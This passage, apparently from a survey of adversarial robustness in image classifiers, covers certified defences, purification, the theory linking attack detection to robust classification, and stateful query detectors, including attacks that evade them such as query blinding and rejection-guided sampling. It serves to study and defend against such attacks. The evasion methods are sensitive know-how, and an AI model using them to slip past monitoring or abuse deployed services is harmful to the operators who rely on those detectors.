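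The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with what the defender has measured. Moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the damage is greatest if the boundary between "dog" and everything else is a flat surface at right angles to the move. The share of "dog" labels then falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. In the example, a change of size 0.3 lowers it from 0.90 to 0.75, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to one half. Every other classifier consistent with the measurements does at least as well, so the formula assumes nothing about $f$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without further assumptions.

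On ImageNet, their best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy, meaning that it labelled 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Their best for a radius of 3.0 had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy. Adding more noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image.

These radii are small in $L_\infty$ terms. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an $L_2$ change of 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by about a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. RobustBench tests ImageNet classifiers against changes of up to four steps per value, so the 49% and the 62% measure robustness to changes of very different sizes.

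Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019. Predicting a label without certifying it requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a faster version of the method and tests it on a Raspberry Pi.

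### Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks

Bound propagation proves robustness under the $L_\infty$ norm by following the whole permitted region through the network. At the input, every value lies in an interval of its original value plus or minus $\epsilon$. If the values entering a layer have centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, then after a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ they have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

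as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out. An activation function that never decreases can be applied directly to both ends of each interval. At the output, the correct label is certain if its logit exceeds every other logit over the whole region.

Suppose two inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, each can change by up to 0.1, and a unit has weights 2 and −1. The range of the unit's value has centre 0.7 and half-width 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the value lies between 0.4 and 1.0.

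The bounds are always valid but often loose. If two units both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and allows any difference from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers this slack accumulates until the bounds are too loose to prove anything, unless the defender trains the network to keep them tight.

Lipschitz networks limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the gap between the top two logits is 0.6 and can shrink by at most 1 for each unit of $L_2$ change to the input, no change smaller than 0.6 can alter the label. This certificate takes almost no computation, because the limit is part of the network's design.

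The CIFAR-10 figures below come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced the Lipschitz network BRONet. IBP (interval bound propagation) is the method just described, and STAPS is a later training method for certification under $L_\infty$.

| Method | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
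|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| STAPS | $L_\infty$, 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| BRONet-L | $L_2$, 36/255 | 81.6% | – | 70.6% |
| BRONet-L | $L_2$, 108/255 | 81.6% | – | 42.5% |

At 8/255, the certified figure is less than half of the 73.7% that adversarial training achieves against known attacks. For the IBP network, the accuracy measured under attack and the accuracy proved differ by only 0.1 points, so its true robust accuracy is about 35% and loose bounds do not directly explain the gap. Training a network to keep its bounds tight makes it much less capable, and the IBP network mislabels half of the unmodified images.

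*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) treats Lipschitz methods as the clear leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them to billions of parameters and reports better results than earlier Lipschitz models on nearly every measure, although an older and smaller model still has higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ budget of 108/255. Synthetic data also helps these methods. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy, so further gains would soon require very large training sets.

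A certificate rules out every attack within its budget, including those nobody has invented yet. It does not guarantee that the label is right, since a wrong label can be just as stable as a correct one. It covers only one norm and one distance, and does not guarantee that the true class stays the same within that distance. A smoothing certificate can also be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.1% in the usual setup. Cohen and colleagues add that an attacker can make a smoothed classifier abstain by finding a change, slightly smaller than the certified radius, that leaves the vote nearly tied.

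### Purification

A defender can clean an image with a diffusion model by adding enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then using the model to remove the noise. The defender hopes to recover a natural picture of the same object.

The first robustness results were too high because the attacks were too weak, a common problem when gradients have to pass through a long, random computation. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lee and Kim defeated an early diffusion defence by Nie and colleagues, then proposed an improved version but tested it only with the same attack. RobustBench can't be used to check such defences, because its entry rules exclude randomness and optimisation loops at test time.

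Compression works on the same principle, since it discards detail that people would not miss. JPEG compression looked like an effective defence until Shin and Song wrote a differentiable version and used it to bypass the defence entirely. Räber and colleagues asked whether newer compression methods, which use neural networks, defend any better. They also re-examined claims from their own earlier work and found its tests inadequate.

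The main comparison is between compressors that reproduce the image as accurately as possible and compressors trained to make the result look realistic. For example, a realistic compressor discards the exact texture of a tree's leaves and generates plausible leaves instead. The attacks included PGD with gradients taken through the whole system and BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the compressor. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet under the most effective attack tried.

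| Compressor | 4/255, less realistic | 4/255, more realistic | 8/255, less realistic | 8/255, more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | – | 0.2% | – |
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% |

Realism helped in every comparison, and Räber and colleagues conclude from further tests that gradient masking does not explain the gain. Keeping 39% accuracy under attack is notable for a classifier that had no adversarial training. But their attacks ran for only 10 steps unless stated otherwise, and they tried only PGD on MRIC, the compressor that gave the 39%. Longer attacks lowered the accuracy of other defences, so these figures may well fall too. Even as reported, they are far below the 62% that adversarial training reaches at 4/255.

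Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, found that compressing an image before an attack can help the attacker. Purification usually applies compression after the attack, when it may remove the attacker's changes. On CIFAR-100, a single-step attack on ordinary images left a ResNet-18 with 23.4% accuracy, and the same kind of attack on JPEG-compressed images left it with 8.5%.

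Their explanation is that compression removes detail the classifier was using, so the image starts out nearer to a decision boundary. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. They did not retrain the classifiers on compressed images, so some of the extra errors may be ordinary mistakes on degraded pictures. On CIFAR-10, PGD already reduced accuracy to zero without compression, so compression could not lower it further. They also offer a proof that compression shrinks the safe distance around an image, but it reverses an inequality. A limit on how fast the output changes guarantees a minimum safe distance, as in Lipschitz networks, but does not set a maximum.

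The two findings are compatible because they concern different threat models. A service that compresses user uploads may gain some protection against attacks made before compression, but it gains none against an attacker who can alter the image afterwards.

### What robustness costs, and where it stops

Every approach that changes the classifier reduces clean accuracy somewhat. Bunzel compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their clean accuracy averaged 12.0 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model and 7.6 below that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, the gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. Comparing models with similar architectures is fairer, because the best ordinary models often have better designs or much more data.

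The newest robust CIFAR-10 models are almost as accurate on clean images as ordinary models. The record holder's clean accuracy is 93.7%, about one point below that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists for comparison. However, the record holder used a much larger network and 300 million additional images, and ordinary training with the same resources would probably reach even higher clean accuracy.

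Defenders can also choose how to balance accuracy on clean images against robustness to attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with a loss called TRADES, which combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for changes in the output under attack, using an adjustable weight to balance the two. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and reaches 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy. Compared with the model that holds the robustness record, its robust accuracy is four points lower and its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher.

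Protection is much weaker against attacks that exceed the training budget. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network held up well at its training budget of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the network at budgets up to 1.0, and training failed at every budget above 0.3. Failure was unavoidable above 0.5, because the attacker can then turn any digit into uniform grey.

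Changing the norm has a similar effect. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under several norms and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. Certified networks have the same limitation. BRONet-L certifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images against $L_2$ changes of 36/255, but an $L_\infty$ attack with a budget of 8/255 reduces its accuracy to 21.0%. Such an attack can move an image by up to 1.74 under $L_2$, about twelve times the certified distance.

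## Whether detecting an attack is easier than classifying it correctly

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* (2021), say that detecting an attack has not proved easier in practice than classifying the attacked image correctly, though they acknowledge the intuition that it should be. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an altered photograph of a cat, whereas a classifier has to recognise the cat. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier still mislabels about a quarter of the images attacked within a budget of 8/255.

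*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that, with unlimited computation, detection has a twofold advantage over correct classification in the size of the perturbations it can withstand. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size $\epsilon$ can build a classifier that withstands changes of size $\epsilon/2$ on at least as many images, and can likewise build such a detector from such a classifier. Both constructions may take an impractical amount of computation.

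### Counting errors when the system can refuse

Let $g$ be a classifier with a detector attached, so that $g(x)$ is either a label or "reject". Its robust risk with detection is

$$R(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{D(x,x') \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big\{g(x) \ne y \;\text{ or }\; g(x') \notin \{y, \text{reject}\}\big\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image counts as an error if the system fails to label the unmodified version correctly, or if some permitted change gets a wrong label past the detector. Rejecting an unmodified image is an error, but rejecting a changed one is not. A system that rejects everything therefore has a risk of 100%.

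Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk. Suppose a system mislabels 5 of 100 unmodified images and rejects 10, and an attacker can get a wrong label accepted for 25 of the other 85. The remaining 60 images give a robust accuracy with detection of 60%. Laidlaw and Feizi, in *Playing it Safe* (2019), had already proposed penalising a classifier for abstaining on unmodified inputs but not on adversarial ones.

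### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's construction takes a possibly attacked image $\hat{x}$ and uses $g$ to find a label for it:

1. Run $g$ on $\hat{x}$. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $g$ accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose $g$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$, meaning that it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, to $\hat{x}$. If $g$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is right. If $g$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search will still find an image that $g$ accepts, because $g$ accepts the original $x$, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$.

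The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ instead of the original. By the triangle inequality,

$$D(x, x') \le D(x, \hat{x}) + D(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

So $x'$ is also within the distance at which $g$ is robust, and since $g$ accepts $x'$, the label it gives must be right. For example, if the detector is robust at 8/255, the attacker moves each pixel value by at most 4 steps and the search moves it by at most 4 more, so the total stays within the 8 steps that the detector's guarantee covers.

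The new classifier therefore handles at $\epsilon/2$ every image that the detector handles at $\epsilon$. Clean accuracy does not fall, because the classifier copies the detector's label whenever the detector gives one.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. To correct the message, the receiver picks the nearest valid one, which works for one flipped bit but not for two. If 000 became 011, for example, the receiver would wrongly pick 111. In Tramèr's version, the natural image is the valid message, the attack is the noise, and the search for a nearby accepted image is the correction.

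Some limits on classifiers therefore also apply to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some budget $\epsilon$. A detector with the same clean accuracy must have equally low robust accuracy at $2\epsilon$, because otherwise the construction would produce a classifier that their proof rules out. (Tramèr's text gives the detector's budget as $\epsilon/2$, but the theorem supports only $2\epsilon$.) Proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not apply to detectors in this way, because the constructed classifier may need unlimited computation.

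### From a classifier to a detector

The converse construction starts with a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$. The new detector rejects an input if the classifier assigns a different label to any point within $\epsilon/2$ of the input, and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ and reaches an image $\hat{x}$ that the classifier mislabels. The point halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier is robust at that distance from $x$, so it labels the halfway point correctly. The detector then rejects $\hat{x}$ because a point within $\epsilon/2$ of it has a different label.

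Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between the original image and the altered one, which some metrics don't guarantee. For example, under $L_0$, if an attack uses its full budget of three pixels, no image differs by only one pixel from both the original and the altered image. The proof works for $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ as long as pixel values can vary continuously.

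This construction lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's *robust* accuracy, because the detector rejects unmodified images that lie too close to the classifier's decision boundary. Applied to the record CIFAR-10 classifier, it would give about 74% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, but clean accuracy would fall from 93.7% to about 74%. Out of every 100 unmodified images, the detector would reject roughly 20 that the classifier labels correctly.

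A certified classifier can efficiently run an approximate version of this detector by rejecting any input whose label it fails to certify. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes its method as such a detector. The method is guaranteed to detect every adversarial example within the budget, but it may also flag some images that nobody attacked.

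### A plausibility check

Researchers have studied robust classification for longer and tested it more thoroughly than detection, so Tramèr proposes using results on robust classification to judge claims about detectors. If a detector's claimed robustness at $\epsilon$ is far above what any known classifier achieves at $\epsilon/2$, its designers have either made a breakthrough in robust classification or overestimated their detector.

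Miller and colleagues, for example, reported results for a CIFAR-10 detector that amount to 75% robust accuracy with detection at an $L_2$ budget of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, where the best classifier then known reached 30%.

Most papers on detectors do not report robust accuracy with detection, but Tramèr derives a lower bound on what they claim by subtracting every kind of error from 100%. On CIFAR-10, Raghuram and colleagues reported a clean error of 5%, a false positive rate of up to 20%, and a miss rate of up to 19% for adaptive attacks with an $L_2$ budget of 4.0. That gives

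$$100\% - 5\% - 19\% - 20\% = 56\%.$$

The bound is conservative because it can subtract the same image twice, for example when the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it. Even so, 56% is far above the 10% that the best classifier reached at half the budget. The same detector's MNIST result is even stranger, because its $L_2$ budget of 8.9 exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often just replace one digit with another.

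Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors. The table lists eight of them, including one by Yu and colleagues and the feature squeezing detector described earlier. The last column is the robust accuracy of the best classifier Tramèr used for comparison, at half the detector's perturbation budget.

| Detector | Images | Norm and budget | Implied claim, with detection | Classifier at half the budget |
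|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | $L_2$, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
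| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the state of the art. Tramèr calls the implied robustness far superior, which is true of most of the 12 but not of the detector by Yu and colleagues, whose margin is two percentage points. Many of the papers reported only how well their detector caught a fixed set of attacks. Tramèr treats these figures as claims about the worst case, although some of the designers may not have meant them that way. A claim that looked implausible in 2022 may also look ordinary once classifiers have improved.

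Only the detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues passed. The first is the noise-based detector that an attack later defeated completely by matching a natural image's logits. Its claim was wrong even though it was modest enough to be plausible. Failing the check is a good reason to look for a stronger attack, but a detector that passes has not been shown to work.

### Certified detectors

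Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison, because no later attack can lower their figures. Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a detector that, for some images, provably either labels the image correctly or abstains under every permitted change. On CIFAR-10, its certified robust accuracy with detection is 37% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Tramèr compares this with a certified classifier from Zhang and colleagues (2020), which reaches 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. In both cases, the detector comes within two percentage points of the classifier at twice the budget.

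The agreement suggests that being able to abstain roughly doubles the budget a defence can withstand, as the theorems would predict. However, it rests on only two pairs of figures, and Tramèr warns that the reduction means less for certified defences. With unlimited computation, anyone could certify an ordinary robust classifier by trying every image within the budget, so a better certified classifier that needs unlimited computation would not be surprising. The detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues is also more practical than the one in Tramèr's proof because it runs efficiently.

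Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, extended the method by giving the network several "abstain" classes instead of one, so that it can assign different kinds of adversarial example to different classes. Adding the classes can fail because the network may leave some unused. They therefore used a training method that pushes the network to use them all, and they report a better balance between clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods achieved.

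### Where the reduction stops

Tramèr's theorem is a proof, so disagreement can only concern its premises and how surprising its conclusion is.

One premise is that $D$ is a true distance, which excludes adversarial patches. In a patch attack, the attacker replaces a small region of the image with any content. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure violates the triangle inequality. If the attacker alters a small square in one corner and the search alters one in the opposite corner, both changes are small. But a single patch covering both squares would fill almost the whole image, so a guarantee against small patches does not cover the combined change. Whether detecting patches is much easier than classifying despite them remains open.

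The search is another limit, because when the detector is a deep network, finding a nearby image that it accepts is a non-convex optimisation problem that no known method is guaranteed to solve. In practice, attackers routinely solve similar problems, since evading a detector also means finding an image that it accepts. A defender could therefore run gradient descent on rejected images and check the labels of the accepted images it finds. If the attacker used at most half the budget, each accepted image either has the right label, in which case the search has recovered the rejected image, or is an adversarial example that evades the detector.

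AID-purifier, a published defence, does something similar. It trains a network to distinguish adversarial from clean images, then moves each input to a nearby point that the network labels as clean before classifying it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked it on CIFAR-10 and measured 43.8% robust accuracy, compared with 49.3% for the same classifier without the purifier. This result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a robust detector. AID-purifier's detector probably isn't robust, and the defence also moves inputs that the detector would have accepted.

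### Whether computing longer buys robustness

The plausibility check also assumes that enormous computation for each image would not otherwise make a classifier robust. The constructed classifier may need that much computation, so its existence would not be surprising if other methods could achieve robustness with the same computation.

Tramèr gives two reasons to think that the shortage is of data rather than computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a synthetic task with Gaussian data, more robust classifiers need more training examples, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the *training* images, so robustness is lacking only on new ones. The construction needs no additional training data because it uses the finished detector. More computation during training helps, as the scaling experiments described earlier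 show, but the constructed classifier uses more only after training.

The most direct evidence for image classifiers comes from Croce and colleagues, who tested nine defences that run an optimisation for every input, changing either the image or part of the network. The defences took between 2 and 518 times as long as the underlying classifier, and all nine had lower robust accuracy than their papers reported. Five started from a classifier that was already robust. Four of these made it less robust, and the fifth made no difference. The largest gain in robust accuracy, from 0% to 33.7%, came from a defence that took 176 times as long as an ordinary classifier, and was still far below what adversarial training achieves.

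Results for language models are more encouraging. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero when OpenAI's reasoning models reasoned for longer. Altered images were an exception. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the most computation tried in those experiments lowered the success rate of these attacks only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues also found that longer reasoning gave a vision-language model little protection until they made its image encoder more robust, after which it helped significantly. This evidence suggests that computation adds to a model's existing robustness but does not replace it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) even found that longer reasoning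 consistently made models less robust when attackers had access to the intermediate steps.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025; revised October 2026) constructs a task in which a defender who computes after seeing the input provably beats every fixed model with a limited training budget. Each input encodes a stage of a long calculation that parallel computing cannot speed up, and a correct answer takes the calculation further. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new inputs, using encryption to hide how far the calculation has gone. Eventually the inputs go beyond anything the model's training could have covered, but a defender who can still compute continues the calculation from the input.

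This result depends on several cryptographic assumptions and a task designed for the proof, so it is weak evidence about photographs. It is consistent with Tramèr's theorem because the attacker in this result may submit any input, not just a slightly changed natural one. Still, it shows that computation at inference can sometimes increase robustness.

The first version of that paper, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* by Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), compared detection with mitigation, which means giving a correct output despite the attack. They proved the two equivalent for classification, even when the attacker and the defender both have limited computation. Counterintuitively, they also found a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The later version explains why classification is special. If two models give an image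 different labels, at least one is wrong, so disagreement can serve as a warning, whereas two different answers to a generative question may both be right.

### What a refusal costs

Robust accuracy with detection gives no penalty for rejecting a changed image. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that rejections can have serious consequences. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, the car may be unable to choose a response, and a person may have to take over. An attacker who only wants to stop the car can therefore succeed by causing a rejection.

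The defence CCAT illustrates the problem. It trains a network to have low confidence on adversarial images and rejects inputs with low confidence. On MNIST, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4, it has 75.5% robust accuracy with detection and rejects only 1.8% of clean images. But for 99.3% of test images, some change of 0.02 or less triggers a rejection.

Chen and colleagues divide the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ at a chosen fraction $\alpha$. For changes up to $\alpha\epsilon$, the system has to give the right label, and rejection counts as an error. For larger changes, up to $\epsilon$, it may either give the right label or reject the input. This measure equals robust accuracy with detection when $\alpha = 0$ and ordinary robust accuracy when $\alpha = 1$. Plotting it for every $\alpha$ lets users weigh rejections according to how serious they are in a particular application.

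They also generalise Tramèr's converse. Take any classifier and reject inputs within $\delta\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. For two classes, they prove that the share of errors at fraction $\alpha$ is at most the original classifier's robust error at a budget of

$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha + \delta)\,\epsilon,\; (1 - \delta)\,\epsilon\}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ and $\delta = \tfrac12$ gives Tramèr's factor of two. A smaller $\delta$ gives less protection but rejects fewer images. Suppose the attack budget is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the classifier labels every image correctly, with each image more than 6 steps from the decision boundary. If the system rejects anything within 2 steps of the boundary, it correctly labels every image changed by up to 4 steps. An image changed by 8 steps can cross the boundary, but by less than 2 steps, so the system rejects it. Rejection helps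 most when many images lie slightly less than the full budget from the boundary, and helps little when most lie much closer.

Their practical version, CPR, uses PGD to look for a different label near each input and rejects the input if it finds one. On MNIST, they applied CPR with a search radius of 0.1 to a network adversarially trained on perturbations of up to 0.3, and attacked it with perturbations of up to 0.4. Robust accuracy with detection was 90%, compared with zero when they rejected low-confidence inputs instead. CPR did better because any image changed by 0.4 is within 0.1 of one changed by only 0.3, which the network usually still labels correctly. If the network mislabels the first image, PGD can therefore usually find a different label nearby.

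The gain on CIFAR-10 is smaller. At 8/255, CPR reaches 57%, compared with 50% for the best confidence-based rejection. At 16/255, CPR reaches only 22%. Chen and colleagues set CPR to reject about 5% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly. They designed several adaptive attacks, some using BPDA, and counted an image as safe only if all of them failed, but no independent team ran those tests. CPR can also do worse than simpler methods when rejecting large changes is heavily penalised, as it did on MNIST at 0.3 under one of their cost functions.

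In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) combine rejection with transduction, in which the defender trains on the unlabelled test inputs, attacked or not, before labelling them. In theory, the combination needs much less training data than the known guarantees for rejection alone, although their method may fail to find a suitable classifier. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, they report robust accuracy of 44.8% for an adversarially trained network, 63.4% with rejection, and 73.9% with both rejection and transduction.

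The figure for rejection alone is doubtful. In another of their tests, also on an adversarially trained network with rejection, an attack using the same loss left robust accuracy at only 45.8%. By that result, rejection would add about one percentage point, not nearly 19. Tramèr's theorem suggests that, unless computation at inference improves robustness, a reject option could have raised the best robust accuracy at 8/255 by about 12 percentage points. This estimate compares the 66.6% that Palumbo and colleagues give as the best robust accuracy without rejection at 8/255 with the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached at 4/255.

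## Detectors that watch a sequence of queries

The detectors described so far judge each input on its own. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can also keep a record of the queries users send. Researchers call a detector that uses this record stateful. An attacker who cannot see the model has to experiment on it with a series of queries, and *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for that series instead of the finished adversarial example.

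### Why a query attack leaves a trace

A white-box attacker gets the gradient from one backward pass, while a black-box attacker has to estimate it from the model's outputs. The NES attack adds small random noise to the image many times, queries the model with each noisy copy, and weights each noise pattern by the loss it produced:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i,$$

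where $u_i$ is a random pattern and $\sigma$ sets its size.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the attacker tries the patterns (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) with $\sigma$ = 0.01. The losses are 1.01, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.99. The formula gives (1.01 + 1.05 − 0.95 − 0.99)/0.04 = 3 for the first pixel and (1.01 − 1.05 + 0.95 − 0.99)/0.04 = −2 for the second, so the attacker should raise the first pixel and lower the second.

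If the service returns only a label, many attacks first look for the decision boundary. They repeatedly halve the distance between an image with the right label and one with a wrong label, then send noisy copies of the point they reach to see which side of the boundary each is on.

Either way, the copies must be close together, because a gradient describes the loss only near one point. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that the $L_2$ distance between consecutive queries in several attacks on ImageNet was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between randomly chosen ordinary images.

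### One history per account

The detector by Chen and colleagues works like this:

1. An encoder network turns each query into 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar numbers to a picture and to a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy.
2. The detector stores these numbers in the history of the user's account.
3. For each new query, it computes the average distance to the 50 nearest queries in that history.
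4. If the average is below a threshold, the provider closes the account.

The detector's threshold was set so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a user sent them all in random order.

Chen and colleagues tested targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Both standard attacks they tried still succeeded every time. NES needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary attack, which starts from an image of the target class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, which is the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can judge another. Since the attacker loses an account with each detection,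 Chen and colleagues measured the defence by the number of accounts needed for one adversarial example.

They also tried to evade the detector with query blinding, in which the attacker transforms each query so that it looks different to the detector but should keep its label. Their best version used a network trained to make these transformations. It succeeded 76% of the time, with 13,400 queries and 97 detections. A detector that compared raw pixels would have caught it only 12 times.

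At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, 13,400 queries cost about $20. Suppose the attacker has only one account, knows when the next query would trigger a detection, and clears the history each time by sending 10,000 unrelated images. Avoiding 97 detections then takes about 970,000 extra queries, which cost roughly $1,500. If the provider instead keeps each query for 100 hours, waiting for the history to expire 97 times takes more than a year.

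### One history for everybody

Li and colleagues objected that attackers can easily open more accounts. When their simulated attackers switched accounts after each ban, Chen and colleagues' detector flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and 78% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. Pooling all users' queries in one history would prevent this, but comparing each new query with that history is slow. With a million stored CIFAR-10 images, the comparison would add about 240 times the classifier's normal running time, according to the 2022 version of *Blacklight*.

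Blacklight avoids the slow comparison by storing a short fingerprint of each image:

1. Add a secret random pattern to the pixel values and round the result coarsely, in steps of 50 on the 0-to-255 scale.
2. Write the values in one long row and cut it into overlapping segments of 20 values. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 segments.
3. Apply a cryptographic hash function to each segment, which turns it into a number that looks random.
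4. Sort these numbers and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if more than 25 of the 50 match the fingerprint of any earlier query, whoever sent it.

Identical segments always produce the same hash, so two nearly identical images share most of their fingerprint. With a lookup table, the time needed to find matches hardly depends on how many fingerprints are stored, and a million fingerprints take up about 2 GB.

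Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on each of four image collections, and it detected every attack before the attack finished. On CIFAR-10, detection took an average of 25 queries for the Boundary attack and 2 to 8 for the others. When the service rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, whereas 89% to 100% of the same attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded without the defence. The false positive rate was below 0.1% on the four collections and reached 1% for some groups of Flickr photographs with the same label.

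They also tried to evade Blacklight by adding noise, rotating the images and taking larger steps. An attacker could instead stop at each rejection and wait for the provider to clear the stored fingerprints. With a daily reset, the fastest such attack took 1,092 days.

### Using the rejections

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a rejection is useful to the attacker because it shows that the last query was too close to an earlier one. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), uses rejections to find the smallest spacing between queries that the detector tolerates.

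For NES on CIFAR-10, the attacker searches for a noise size between 0.05 and 0.5, starting with 20 noisy copies of the image at the midpoint, 0.275. If the detector rejects too many, the noise has to be larger, so the search continues in the upper half of the range; otherwise it continues in the lower half. After ten rounds, the attacker estimates the gradient with the noise size found and replaces any rejected query with a new random one. OARS tunes the step size the same way and stops the search for the decision boundary before successive queries get too close together.

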